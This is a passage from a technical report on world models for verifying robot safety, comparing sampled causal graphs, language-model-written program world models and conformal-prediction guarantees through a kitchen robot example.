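Most of the recent large models don't try to sample. Stith, Rahmani and Cresswell (2026) report in their survey, *Causal Foundation Models*, that several return a single graph or a table of arrow probabilities. *Arrow* (Thompson, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) returns a single graph and rules out loops. *DAG-FM* (2026) defines its task as approximating the posterior over graphs, but Stith and colleagues describe its output as a prediction of the true graph. *DCD-PFN* (2026) learns posteriors for small neighbourhoods of variables,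 then assembles them into one graph. *Amortized Causal Discovery with Prior-Fitted Networks* (2025) provides a distribution over loop-free graphs, but fits it afresh to each dataset.

A single best causal graph may be enough for a biologist choosing the next experiment, but it is risky for a verifier because passive observations often fit several graphs equally well. Suppose wet tiles and slips occur together. Wet tiles may cause slips, or a robot that slips may spill water on the tiles. Drying the floor prevents slips only if the first explanation is right. A sampler that draws both graphs lets the verifier test a plan against each, while a model that returns one graph may pick the wrong one without any sign that another fits equally well.

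### Sampling programs

A program can describe much more of a kitchen than a causal graph, which has a fixed list of variables, because a program can include loops, objects that come and go, and quantities that nobody listed in advance. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest inferring programs with sequential Monte Carlo, and cite Saad and colleagues (2023), who use it to revise a theory gradually as new observations arrive.

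The method starts with a population of programs drawn from the prior, say 1,000, of which 900 describe a sound floor and 100 a slick one. After each crossing, the computer multiplies each program's weight by the probability that program assigned to what happened. After ten crossings without a slip, each sound-floor program has a weight of about 0.99 and each slick-floor program about 0.11. The computer then draws a new population of 1,000 in proportion to these weights. It contains about 12 slick-floor programs, which matches the posterior of 1.2 per cent. Small random edits to the programs keep the population from filling up with identical copies.

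The symbolic approach is weakest on rare theories. If the theory that a wheel is failing has a prior of one in 10,000, there is about a 90 per cent chance that the first 1,000 programs don't include it. Later evidence of wheel trouble can't increase the weight of a missing program, and random edits may take a long time to produce it.

A neural network can use the data to propose programs that are likely to fit. Suppose it proposes the failing wheel once in every 100 draws, 100 times more often than the prior would. Each copy then starts with a weight of 0.01, which cancels the difference. The network therefore affects how quickly the method finds good theories, while the weights correct the probabilities. With enough samples, the answer approaches the exact posterior even if the network's proposals are poor, as long as every relevant program has some chance of being proposed. This is probably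 the best argument for the hybrid, since the result depends less on the accuracy of a network that nobody can inspect. A language model that writes code could also make the proposals, but the correction requires knowing how likely it was to write each program.

Dalrymple and colleagues note that the samples can in turn train the network. That should make good proposals more common, but it could also entrench omissions, because the network can't train on theories that were never sampled.

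### Checking the samples

Suppose the robot proposes to carry the pan and the sampler has drawn N theories. The verifier checks whether the chance of injury under each theory is within a set limit, then calculates how much posterior probability could belong to theories that fail the check.

Let p be the total probability of the failing theories. If the draws are independent, the chance that all N pass is (1 − p)ᴺ, which is close to e^(−pN) when p is small. This falls to 5 per cent when pN is about 3. If every sampled theory passes, the verifier can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that

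p < 3 / N

With 3,000 samples the bound is 0.1 per cent. GFlowNets suit this calculation because they build each graph from scratch, so the draws are independent. Successive graphs from a Markov chain resemble each other, and programs in a sequential Monte Carlo population may be copies of the same ancestor, so 3,000 samples from either method can carry much less information than 3,000 independent ones.

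The bound on p also bounds the overall risk. Even if an injury is certain under every failing theory, the average chance of injury is at most p plus the limit that the other theories stayed within. To get below the kitchen's threshold of one in 100,000, the verifier could set that limit at one in 200,000 and draw 600,000 samples, which would bound p at one in 200,000 as well. If each check takes a second, checking one action takes a week of computing. Engineers could run checks in parallel or reuse them for similar actions, but a robot can't wait a week to act.

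If some theories fail, the verifier blocks the robot and can list those theories, so people know what to test. The samples also make the cautious rule of Bengio and colleagues workable at moderate values of α. With α at 0.01, a theory with a posterior of 1 per cent should appear about 30 times in 3,000 draws and will almost certainly appear at least once. Sampling can't help with the α of 10⁻³¹ that a rich language of theories might require.

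### Theories the sampler never draws

The 3/N bound applies to the distribution that the sampler draws from, which may differ from the exact posterior. Suppose the theory that the robot's gripper is failing has a posterior probability of 2 per cent, but the trained network never draws it. All 3,000 samples might pass, and the verifier would then report that theories that fail the check have less than 0.1 per cent of the probability, when they have at least 2 per cent. Drawing three million samples would lower the reported figure to 0.0001 per cent, which is even further from the true value.

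A correct bound has to include the sampler's own error. Let ε be the largest possible difference between the sampler's probability for any group of theories and the exact posterior. Then the failing theories have a posterior of at most 3/N + ε, and only a better sampler can reduce ε. In the five-variable test of 2023, a small problem on which the sampler did very well, the typical error in an arrow's probability was about 0.02. Some of this may come from the limited number of draws used to measure it, but an ε of that size would be 20 times the 0.1 per cent bound.

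Missed theories are hard to prevent because the number of graphs grows faster than exponentially. If the order of the variables is fixed and arrows can run only forwards, each pair either has an arrow or doesn't. Ten variables form 45 pairs, which gives 2⁴⁵ graphs. An eleventh variable adds ten pairs, which multiplies the number of graphs by 1,024, and a twelfth multiplies it again by 2,048. Across all orders, the total rises from 25 graphs on three variables to about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ on ten. A training run that scored a billion different graphs would cover about one in four billion of the ten-variable graphs.

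Training also tends to concentrate on graphs the sampler already favours. Deleu and colleagues add random moves so that the sampler explores others, and in theory every step must have some chance of appearing in training. In a finite run, the sampler can still miss a good graph if all the graphs leading to it fit the data badly. This won't show up in the training loss, which measures only the steps visited in training.

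The problem can be severe. In the same 2022 comparison, BCD Nets, which fits a distribution over graphs by a different technique, returned only two distinct graphs in 1,000 draws on the protein data. If both had passed a safety check, the 3/N rule would have put the share of theories that fail below 0.3 per cent. BCD Nets' failure was easy to spot because many other graphs fit the data just as well. Calibration tests can catch subtler errors, but they too depend on which cases people think to test.

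One partial remedy is to train a second sampler that draws dangerous theories more often. The training condition works with any positive score, so engineers could use prior times likelihood times the chance of injury. In the earlier example with three theories, the failing gripper would then make up about half of the draws instead of 2 per cent, and normal operation less than 3 per cent. The verifier would get many more dangerous theories for the same effort, but training would have to include calculating harm, and this sampler could also miss some dangerous theories.

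Even a perfect sampler of causal graphs would place arrows only between variables that people have listed. Peng and colleagues also assume that no unlisted variable affects two of the listed ones.

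## The case for world models written as code by language models

One proposal is that a capable language model should write the world model as code. A language model that has read thousands of accident reports can include steam, loose handles and worn wheels in a program without anyone listing them first. People can then read, run and test the code, and a proof tool can sometimes analyse it. Joshua Tenenbaum, Vikash Mansinghka, Kevin Ellis and their co-authors did much of the research behind this idea. Most of that research is about human thinking or agents that learn from little data, not safety, though Tenenbaum also co-wrote the 2024 paper that defined guaranteed-safe AI.

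The language model writes the program but does not run it. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) contrasts this with systems in which the language model itself predicts what follows each action. *Generating Code World Models with Large Language Models* (2024) was an early paper to call the written program a "code world model", but the name now has a second meaning. *Code World Model* (2026) describes a language model that the FAIR CodeGen Team trained on records of running Python programs, so that it would learn to simulate what code does. This model, CWM, has 32 billion parameters, and *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) reports that it scored 65.8 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair. CWM is a neural network, so it is no easier for a verifier to analyse than any other network of its size.

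### Write, run and repair

Early work used the language model as a translator. In *From Word Models to World Models* (Wong, Grand and colleagues, 2023), it turns English sentences into lines of a probabilistic program, and a separate inference algorithm does the reasoning. For example, if someone reports the result of a tug-of-war match, the new line conditions the program on that result, and the algorithm works out who is likely to win the next match. The paper illustrates this with small examples about uncertain events, family trees, physical scenes and other people's plans, but doesn't measure how often the translations are right.

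*WorldCoder, a Model-Based LLM Agent* (Tang, Key and Ellis, 2024) added a loop that uses experience to correct the code. An agent first takes a few random actions and records what happens. GPT-4 receives a sample of the records and writes two Python functions, one that predicts the next state of the world and one that predicts the reward. The system runs the functions on every recorded step, then sends GPT-4 the steps they failed to predict and asks it to fix the code. The system keeps several versions of the program and usually repairs one that explains much of the data or has had few repairs. A conventional planning algorithm then uses the program to choose actions, and any wrong prediction starts another round of repairs.

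The loop needs very little data. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, WorldCoder had a working model after 50 actions, while deep reinforcement learning took more than a million steps to learn levels with two boxes. Writing the model cost about $15 in language-model use. GPT-4 almost certainly knew Sokoban already, so Tang and colleagues added teleportation gates that stop working when a box blocks them, and the agent learned that rule too. *Learning Abstractions for Hierarchical Planning in Program-Synthesis Agents* (2026) reports a successor that needs even less data in similar small game worlds. But WorldCoder assumes that the same action in the same state always has the same result and that the state arrives as a list of objects, and neither is true in a kitchen.

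### Bounding harm in a toy kitchen

The advantage for a verifier is easiest to see in a program short enough to check by hand. Suppose a language model has written this one for a robot carrying a hot pan across three tiles while a child plays nearby:

```python
def step(tile, child, move):
    # tile:  0, 1 or 2 (3 means the pan has arrived)
    # child: distance from the robot, in paces
    # move:  0 or 1 paces closer; the child chooses
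    child = max(0, child - move)
    slip = 0.01 if tile == 1 else 0.001   # tile 1 is wet
    if flip(slip):                        # true with probability slip
        return "burned" if child == 0 else "spilled"
    return tile + 1, child
```

The robot starts on tile 0 with the child two paces away. The program assigns a probability to slipping but not to the child's moves, so the checker has to assume the worst sequence of moves. Before the pan arrives, only six combinations of tile and distance can occur, and the checker can work backwards through them.

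On the last tile, the worst case is that the child is next to the robot, and the chance of a burn is 0.001. On the wet tile, a child one pace away can step in. The robot then slips with probability 0.01, and if it doesn't, it still has the last tile to cross, which gives 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001 = 0.01099. On the first tile, the child can't get close enough to be burned, so the total is 0.999 × 0.01099, or about 1.1 per cent. No behaviour the program allows can produce a higher figure. The limit was one in 100,000, so the verifier rejects the plan.

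If we add a rule that the robot sets the pan down and waits whenever the child is one pace away or closer, the same enumeration shows that no sequence of moves leads to "burned", so the bound is zero and the plan passes. Probabilistic model checkers, such as PRISM, automatically calculate such bounds for much larger programs, but a learned predictor's output doesn't come with one.

The bound depends on every line of the program being right. If a real child can cover two paces while the robot crosses one tile, the child can wait until the robot reaches the wet tile and then run in. The worst-case risk is then 0.999 × 0.01, or about 1 per cent, although the verifier proved a risk of zero. The program also leaves out a child knocking over a pan that the robot has set down on the floor. Someone reading the code could notice either problem, which the enumeration can't reveal.

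Enumeration can also check the program itself, if the true rules exist as code. Aguilar Martín (2026), in *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, had a language model write the rules of tic-tac-toe, then compared the result with a correct implementation in all 5,478 reachable positions. The two agreed on all 16,167 possible moves, on the legal moves in every unfinished position, and on when games end and who wins. But checking even a modest game this way takes a lot of computation. Trike, another board game in the paper, has more than three million positions on a small board.

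### How accurate the programs are

The programs are very accurate when somebody supplies written rules. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, a Google DeepMind study, Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025) gave the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro the rules of ten games and five recorded plays of each. Four of the games were new, so the model couldn't have seen their code in training. The model wrote a program for each game. Each recorded step became an automatic test, and the model revised the program until the program passed every test or the model ran out of attempts.

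In the five games with no hidden information, this produced correct programs. A planner using them played about as well as the same planner using the game's real code. In four of the five games with hidden information, the programs got 98 to 100 per cent of 10,000 fresh test steps right. The exception was gin rummy, whose scoring has many stages. After 500 calls to the language model, its program still failed on a fifth to a quarter of the test steps. Gemini 2.5 Pro is now an old model, and current ones would probably do better.

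These tests relied on recordings that revealed the hidden information after each game. Lehrach and colleagues also tried recordings that showed only what one player could see. In a bargaining game, the function for inferring the hidden information passed every test used to build it, but gave a correct answer in only 67 per cent of new cases. A robot usually has only this second kind of recording, because it doesn't find out afterwards how slippery the floor was.

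Accuracy drops sharply when a program has to be learned from watching, without written rules. Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *PoE-World*, tried this on two Atari video games, with less than a minute of play from each as a demonstration. Their system doesn't look for one large program. A language model writes hundreds of small ones, each describing a single regularity, such as that touching a skull kills the player. Each small program i gives a probability pᵢ to a possible next scene o, and the system combines them as

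p(o) ∝ p₁(o)^θ₁ · p₂(o)^θ₂ · p₃(o)^θ₃ · …

The weights θ come from fitting the recorded play. A program that predicts badly gets a low weight and is eventually dropped, so one mistake doesn't ruin the whole model.

For the difficult video game Montezuma's Revenge, the combined model had more than 4,000 lines of code. WorldCoder's model had fewer than 100 and wrongly allowed the player to fly. On 1,000 randomly chosen frames, the larger model predicted the whole next scene correctly 31 per cent of the time, against 10 per cent for WorldCoder. For single attributes of moving objects, the figures were 76 and 58 per cent. A planner using the larger model collected the first key in five of nine attempts, and no other method in the comparison ever collected it. These results are impressive for a minute of data, but nowhere near good enough to certify a risk of one in 100,000. The system also needed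 an object detector, which Piriyakulkij and colleagues had to patch by hand for each game.

*LLM-Guided Probabilistic Program Induction for POMDP Model Estimation* (Curtis, Tang and colleagues, 2025) applied this approach to problems closer to a household robot's. With ten demonstrations by people as data, a language model wrote short probabilistic programs to model worlds that an agent can only partly see. The programs described the starting state, how the state changes, what the agent observes and what rewards it gets. In one test, a four-legged robot searched two real rooms for an apple. The program correctly captured that the apple was always on a certain kind of furniture, so the robot didn't search elsewhere. Only the apple's position varied in these rooms, and the team had already made a 3D scan of the furniture.

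### Hazards that the data leave out

In one of the simulated worlds that Curtis and colleagues used, a strip of lava lay between the agent and its goal. The people giving the demonstrations knew to avoid it, so a version of the system that learned only from the demonstrations had no example of what lava does, and its agent walked in and died. The full system could use its own experience to repair its program afterwards. This works in a simulator, but a robot in a kitchen would learn about burns only after a child had been burned.

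Aguilar Martín measured the same kind of failure more precisely, using a small chess-like game with an added rule that the player with more pieces wins if the game reaches 100 moves. This rule decides about 2.5 per cent of games between random players, but roughly half of games between competent ones. A language model received the other rules and about 40 random games, and had to write a program that predicted every step of those games.

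The chance that the rule never comes up in 40 random games is 0.975⁴⁰, or about 36 per cent. It did not come up in ten of 20 attempts, and nine of the resulting programs passed with a perfect score. A planner using those nine won 34.5 per cent of its games, while a planner using the true rules won about half against an equal opponent. In a cleaner comparison, Aguilar Martín used a hand-written program that lacked only this rule. The program was right about more than 98 per cent of the positions that came up in play, but a planner using it won only 40.4 per cent of games, compared with 49.5 per cent for one using the full rules.

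The same arithmetic applies to accidents. A hazard that shows up in one crossing in 1,000 has about a 61 per cent chance of being absent from 500 recorded crossings, in which case a program that omits it would fit all 500 perfectly. A robot that optimizes hard for fast deliveries also behaves more like the competent player than the random player. If the program wrongly implies that a shortcut is harmless, the robot will find the shortcut and use it often.

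More examples of the same kind didn't help. The language models encoded the rules they were given but didn't work out the missing one from the games, even when Aguilar Martín chose examples that showed it. Testing the situations a strong player would reach did help. In another game, designed so that a faulty program passes 2,000 random plays, replacing just one of them with a competent planner's play exposed the fault. But that planner had access to the true game. The equivalent for a robot would be a trusted simulator, and a team that had one would have less need for one written by a language model.

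Open-ended domains pose a different problem, because nobody knows in advance which rules to supply. Worden argues that a world model used as a guardrail has to include people's social and mental lives, because many of an AI system's unforeseen effects occur there. No fixed program could cover all of this. Wong, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models*, suggest that people manage by building a small model for each question, and they built a system that does the same. A language model translates the question into code with gaps, adds relevant background knowledge in plain English, sketches which quantities depend on which, and then writes a program that fills the gaps. At each stage the system generates several versions and keeps the one the language model scores highest. An ordinary inference algorithm then computes the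 answer.

Wong and colleagues tested this on stories about sporting events in three experiments, the last of which added details that volunteers had made up. The system's answers matched human judgments better than those of a language model alone. This is good evidence that such a system can take in considerations nobody planned for, but not that its programs are accurate, because the target was what people believe about the matches rather than who would win. The system also writes a new program for each question, which makes safety harder to ensure. The program for "is the floor slick?" and the one for "will the robot fall?" may rest on different assumptions, and people can't audit a new program every time the robot moves.

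### Programs too general to analyse

The toy kitchen was easy to check because it has few states and no open-ended loops. Python doesn't impose these limits. No algorithm can determine for every program whether it will ever reach a given line, because that algorithm would also solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved impossible. Proofs are still possible for many programs, but when a language model writes unrestricted code, there is no guarantee that its next program will be one of them.

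Curtis and colleagues ran into this problem in practice. They wanted to know whether each recorded event was possible according to the program, but they note that most probabilistic programming languages, including Pyro, which they used, can't determine this by analysis. They therefore ran the program many times and treated any event that never occurred as impossible. This is reasonable for finding bugs, but a safety verifier can't use the same approximation, because a harm with a probability of one in 100,000 would usually not occur in a few thousand runs.

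Their scoring rule has the related weakness of not testing whether a program's probabilities are accurate. A program gets full marks if it gives every recorded event a probability above zero, however small, so one that puts the chance of a slip at 0.1 per cent scores the same as one that puts it at 20 per cent. The rule makes programs err towards allowing too many outcomes, which is the right direction for safety. A verifier could use such a program as a list of what might happen, but would need to get the probabilities from somewhere else.

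The obvious reply is to make the language model write in a restricted language. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* describes a system that models websites as finite-state machines, in which a computer can check every transition. Scenic, a probabilistic language for describing traffic and robot scenes, allows more than a finite-state machine but less than a general-purpose language. An engineer can write that a pedestrian stands somewhere within two metres of a parked car, but the code that lays out the scene cannot branch on a random value. This restriction makes scenes easier to sample and analyse. But a separate simulator moves the cars, so a bound on harm would have to cover the simulator's code too.

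Restricting the language in which world models are written has drawbacks. Tang and colleagues prefer Python because they think a general-purpose learner needs a language that can express anything. Piriyakulkij and colleagues remark that earlier systems with restricted languages did well on benchmarks designed together with those languages. They also found in 2025 that language models wrote simple, deterministic Python much better than probabilistic programs, presumably because their training data contained more of it, though the difference may have shrunk since. For engineered settings such as a warehouse or a website, giving up some expressiveness to get a definite bound seems worthwhile. For a kitchen, someone would have to round continuous positions and speeds into a finite number of states and show that the rounding is a sound abstraction.

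*PoE-World* shows how the aims of planning and safety can conflict. Its combined model allows too many futures, including some that are physically impossible. The system therefore learns extra constraints that rule these out, which raised the planner's success in Montezuma's Revenge from two of nine attempts to five of nine. But the extra futures make a model conservative. If a constraint learned from a minute of play excluded a rare but real event, a verifier would treat that event as impossible.

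### Several programs instead of one

Most of these systems act on a single program, which carries the same risk as relying on a single best causal graph. The natural remedy is to keep several programs and weight them.

*Model Discovery Agent* (Murphy, 2026) describes a system that does this for scientific experiments. It starts with a pool of candidate models, fits each one's parameters, and weights the models by how well they explain the data. It then runs the experiment for which their predictions differ most. If the best model predicts badly, the system prompts a language model for new candidates, and it drops the weakest to keep the pool small. Unlike a GFlowNet, the language model only supplies candidates, and a separate calculation determines their weights.

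In two of the three main tests, the weight of a model was proportional to e^(−BIC/2), where BIC is a standard approximation that penalizes complexity. For a model with k fitted numbers and a best likelihood of L on n observations, this comes to

weight ∝ L / n^(k/2)

With 25 observations, each additional fitted number divides a model's weight by five, so it has to improve the fit by at least that factor to be worth including.

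The first test covered 57 artificial enzyme reactions, whose rates depend on seven quantities such as temperature and acidity. With 25 experiments per reaction, the system predicted rates under new conditions better than a rival that combined a language model with an evolutionary search for formulas. This comparison includes only the 115 of 171 attempted runs in which the rival could be scored at every stage. In the second test, the system had six experiments on each of 30 simulated diabetes patients and again predicted the effects of new meals and insulin doses better than the alternatives. The third test used simulated nerve cells that behave partly at random, with ten experiments each. Including the randomness in the models made a large difference. In one example, the error was 0.38 with it and 7.41 without it.

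In one of the failures, the true reaction rate keeps rising as more of the starting chemical is added, but after 15 experiments the system had chosen a law in which the rate levels off. The formula is short and any chemist could read it, but at concentrations well above the tested range it would understate the rate by an amount that grows without limit. If the danger were a runaway reaction, a verifier using this law would approve unsafe quantities. Keeping several models helps here only if the verifier uses them, and for the enzyme reactions Murphy's system predicted using only the model with the highest weight.

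The weights also cover only the models in the pool. Murphy's system looks for new models when predictions fail, which is an advantage over methods with a fixed list of theories. But a loose pan handle that hasn't come off yet produces no failed predictions, so nothing would prompt the search.

A safety team could deliberately prompt the language model for theories that predict harm. WorldCoder already requires its language model to write a program that fits the data and also implies that some sequence of actions reaches the goal, which encourages the agent to explore. To encourage caution instead, the team could replace the goal with an injury. The language model would then have to find a program that explains everything seen so far and in which the robot's plan hurts someone. This would be one practical way to search for alarming but plausible theories, a problem that Bengio and colleagues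 left open in 2024. Nobody has shown how well it works, and the team would still need a sensible prior to distinguish a plausible hazard, such as a loose handle, from a far-fetched disaster that fits the data equally well.

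## The case for statistical guarantees around an opaque model

Many researchers in control engineering and robotics would leave the world model as an opaque network and measure how wrong it is. They compare its predictions with data it didn't train on, then give the robot a safety margin large enough to cover errors of that size. This approach doesn't require anyone to interpret the network or compute bounds from its weights.

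Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024) survey the main technique, conformal prediction, in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*. They acknowledge that it gives up strict soundness, because a verifier's verdict of "safe" is correct only with a chosen probability. Such a guarantee can still satisfy the definition of guaranteed-safe AI, which allows probabilistic bounds.

The approach could also help a learned Bayesian predictor. Comparing its predictions with outcomes can reveal both approximation error and misspecification. Unlike the cautious posterior bound of Bengio and colleagues, a statistical guarantee doesn't require the true theory to be among those considered.

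### Split conformal prediction

Suppose a network predicts where the child will be one second from now. To apply split conformal prediction, engineers first set aside 99 recorded crossings and pick one moment from each.

1. Run the network on each of the n = 99 cases and record the distance between the predicted and actual positions. This distance is the case's score.
2. Choose an acceptable miss rate δ, here 0.05.
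3. Sort the scores and take the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − δ)⌉-th smallest, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. Here that is 100 × 0.95 = 95, so take the 95th smallest. Call it C, and suppose it is 0.6 metres.
4. On a new crossing, draw a circle of radius C around the predicted position.

The circle contains the child with a probability of at least 95 per cent. If nothing distinguishes the new case from the 99 old ones, its error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 (smallest) to 100 (largest). The child is outside the circle only if the rank is 96 or higher, which has a probability of 5 per cent.

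This argument doesn't depend on how the network works or how good it is. The guarantee would still hold for a bad network, but C would be perhaps three metres, and the circle would fill the kitchen.

The method needs a minimum amount of data. If the formula requires the 100th smallest of 99 scores, C is infinite. To keep C finite, n must be at least (1 − δ)/δ, which is 19 cases for a miss rate of 5 per cent and 99,999 for a miss rate of one in 100,000.

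The ranking argument assumes that the errors are *exchangeable*, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent draws from a single source are exchangeable. If the engineers collected their data on calm mornings but the robot works just before dinner, the new error may nearly always be the largest, and the true miss rate could be as high as 100 per cent.

Even a small change in conditions can break a statistical guarantee. In a simulated F-16 example from the survey by Lindemann and colleagues, the average starting altitude dropped from 1,000 to 998 feet and the average speed rose from 650 to 651 feet per second. The more precise of two conformal methods then fell below the 80 per cent coverage it was meant to guarantee. The other method kept its coverage only because its bounds were already very loose.

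### From an error bound to a plan

Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction*, show how a planner can use C. Suppose the pan can burn the child only from less than one metre away. The planner then has to stay at least 1.6 metres from the child's *predicted* position. If the prediction is off by at most 0.6 metres, the real distance is at least one metre. More generally, let c be a function that is zero or more when the situation is safe, and suppose an error of one metre changes c by at most L. The planner then requires

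c(robot, predicted child) ≥ L · C

A plan with T steps could fail at any of them, so the planner allows each step a miss rate of δ/T. For 20 steps and an overall δ of 0.05, that is 0.25 per cent per step, which requires at least 399 calibration crossings instead of the 99 in the example.

In a simulation with three pedestrians, 2,000 calibration trajectories and the same settings, the predicted regions contained the pedestrians throughout 498 of 500 test trajectories, while the guarantee required about 475. In a driving simulator, a car crossed a busy junction 100 times and broke its safety constraint once, while the theorem allows about five violations.

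The driving test departed from the theorem in two ways. Each run had 60 steps, but there was too little calibration data to divide δ by 60, so the researchers divided it by 30. This allows a miss rate of 10 per cent over the whole run instead of 5. They also let the planner break the margin, with a penalty, when it couldn't find a plan that kept it. The theorem assumes that such a plan always exists, but one may not exist in a small kitchen with large error circles.

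### Intervals for transition probabilities

The 95 per cent figure averages over the calibration data as well as over new crossings. Engineers have only one calibration set, and its coverage may be lower than this average. With 99 cases and δ = 0.05, the true coverage for a given set follows a Beta(95, 5) distribution. Its mean is 95 per cent, but about one set in 40 gives coverage below 90 per cent.

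A *probably approximately correct* (PAC) guarantee handles the two kinds of luck separately, by limiting the miss rate to δ with a chosen confidence that the data weren't misleading. In *Robust Control for Dynamical Systems With Non-Gaussian Noise via Formal Abstractions* (2023), Badings, Romao and colleagues use PAC guarantees to build a world model from samples. They divide the possible states into a finite number of regions, then use noise samples to estimate how likely each action is to lead from one region to another. Each estimate is an interval that contains the true probability with high confidence. *Data-driven Interval MDP for Robust Control Synthesis* (2024) similarly derives its intervals from the number of samples that land inside and outside each region.

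The result is an *interval Markov decision process*, a list of states and actions with a lowest and highest probability for every transition. The verifier looks for the policy π that does best when the probabilities P take the worst values the intervals allow:

max over π of (min over P of the probability of reaching the goal safely)

In the previous section's three-tile kitchen, the worst-case risk of a burn was 1.1 per cent, assuming slip probabilities of exactly 1 per cent on the wet tile and 0.1 per cent on the dry ones. If those probabilities were estimated from tests in which the robot slipped on 10 of 1,000 wet crossings and 1 of 1,000 dry ones, the upper ends of standard 95 per cent intervals would be about 1.8 and 0.56 per cent. Using these upper values raises the worst-case risk to about 2.4 per cent. Ten times as much data with the same slip rates would lower it to about 1.4 per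 cent.

In a large model, all the intervals must be right at once. With 100 million of them, 99 per cent confidence in the whole set could require a failure probability of only one in ten billion for each. Even so, under Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages of independent samples, such an interval extends only about 2.8 times as far from the estimate as a one-sided 95 per cent bound does.

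This method produces an explicit model with formal semantics, even if the samples come from a black box. Badings and colleagues have solved models with hundreds of millions of transitions, but they assume the system's equations are linear and known, so only the noise has to be learned. And if the samples come from a learned simulator, the intervals describe the simulator rather than the kitchen.

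The number of regions is also an obstacle for learned world models, which usually compress camera images into a long list of numbers called a latent state. One experiment in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) uses a latent state of 544 numbers. Splitting each number's range in half would create about 10¹⁶⁴ regions.

### Safety filters in latent space

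That 2025 paper proposes an approximate alternative called a latent safety filter. One network learns which latent states count as failures. Another uses futures predicted by the world model to learn a value V(z), which estimates how close the robot will come to failure from state z if it does everything it can to avoid failing. When a proposed action leads to a state whose value is too low, the filter switches to a backup policy.

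This can prevent accidents that are hard to describe in equations, such as spills. But *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) points out that training and using the filter both depend on the futures the world model predicts. If the model wrongly predicts that a pan will stay upright, the filter can make the same mistake.

*Pixels to Proofs* (Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) adds conformal error bounds to a planner that works in latent space. At each step, the method surrounds the predicted latent state with a region that should contain the true one, and it calculates how these regions grow over the plan. The planner must keep every region within the part of latent space that the calibration data cover and away from states that a separately calibrated classifier labels unsafe.

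They tested this in simulation with 35 combinations of start and goal per task. When two robot arms had to move a rope around an obstacle, the planner was safe in every run. Versions without the error tubes were safe in 69 to 78 per cent of runs, and a latent safety filter in 37 per cent. When an arm had to keep a cube below a height limit, the planner was safe in 94 per cent of runs with the tubes and 25 to 31 per cent without them, and the latent safety filter was safe in none. On a third task, all these methods were safe in every run.

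These improvements are large and took little extra computation. But after 35 runs without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 8 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The containment theorem also assumes that prediction errors made while the planner is in control are exchangeable with those in the calibration data. Nath and colleagues support this assumption by calibrating on varied, randomized runs, but they don't prove it.

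### Average coverage and particular dangers

A safety filter that misses 2 per cent of hazards overall can miss a much higher share of one kind. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) demonstrate this in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* with a simulated ball in a maze. A block sits in a different place in each episode, and a push is hazardous if it makes the ball hit the block or a wall. They calibrated several filters to let through at most 2 per cent of hazardous pushes.

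A filter that read the world model's latent state let through 1.8 per cent of all hazards but 15.3 per cent of those caused by the block. The world model had learned to predict its own next latent state without tracking the block, although the block was visible in the images. To confirm this, Mootz and colleagues made 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same push was hazardous in one and safe in the other. The filter made the same decision for both scenes in every pair.

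Calibration can't restore information the network has discarded. It can only make the filter more cautious, and this filter refused 30 per cent of safe pushes. A filter with its own image encoder, trained only to recognize hazards, refused 16 per cent and let through 2.9 per cent of block hazards. The planner reached 72 per cent of the reachable goals with this second filter and 39 per cent with the first. This seems a good reason not to judge safety from a representation that a network learned for another purpose.

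A guarantee for each particular situation would solve the problem, but the survey by Lindemann and colleagues notes that such a guarantee is impossible without further assumptions, such as a finite set of inputs. When positions and speeds vary continuously, the same situation never exactly recurs. The data therefore can't rule out large errors in some narrow range of situations between the recorded ones.

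Engineers can calibrate separately for each kind of hazard, but, as with explicit models, someone has to think of that kind first. To guarantee a 2 per cent miss rate, they need at least 49 recorded hazards of each kind.

### Planners that change the data

Conformal prediction gives a guarantee for cases that arise in the same way as the calibration data, but a planner doesn't choose its actions that way. Suppose a filter misses 2 per cent of hazardous plans, and the planner keeps proposing plans until one passes. If it tries 100 hazardous plans and the filter's errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 87 per cent. Similar plans tend to share errors, so the real figure could be lower, but the search still favours plans whose danger the filter underestimates.

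Mootz and colleagues calibrated their filters on random pushes and left pushes chosen by a planner for future work. The survey also lists the coupling between a controller and its own error bounds as an open problem.

People also react to robots. In 2022 Lindemann and colleagues assumed that the car doesn't change how pedestrians walk, but acknowledged that this assumption can fail if the car gets too close to them. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a slower reaction, in which a self-driving car might cover a million miles safely, and then human drivers might get used to such cars and start driving more aggressively around them. They recommend assuming that conditions will change, since powerful AI would itself create new ones.

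### What the repairs cost

The survey describes several ways to relax exchangeability. One is *robust* conformal prediction, which allows for any change in distribution up to a stated size. This size can be measured by total variation distance, the largest difference in any event's probability between calibration and use. If this distance is at most ε, engineers can calibrate to a miss rate of about δ − ε, and the rate in use will stay below δ. In the F-16 example, ε was about 0.129 and δ was 0.2, so the method had to calibrate to roughly 0.07, which restored its coverage but widened the bounds.

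With a δ of 0.05, the same change would have made the bounds infinite. For a risk limit of one in 100,000, the method could tolerate only a change smaller than that, and measuring such a small difference between two sets of kitchens would take an enormous amount of data.

*Weighted* conformal prediction gives more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new conditions. It can avoid such wide bounds, but engineers must know how much more or less common each situation has become, and the relation between situations and outcomes must stay the same. This might work for a robot that moves to homes with more tiled floors, but not once a child has learned to tease the robot, because the same situations then lead to different outcomes.

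*Adaptive* conformal prediction needs no assumption about how conditions change. It widens its bounds after each miss and narrows them after each success. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) uses it in a latent safety filter. At each step, the method compares the latent state the model predicted with the one inferred from the new observation. Recent errors set the radius of a ball around the next prediction, and the filter scores the action by the worst value of V it finds in the ball.

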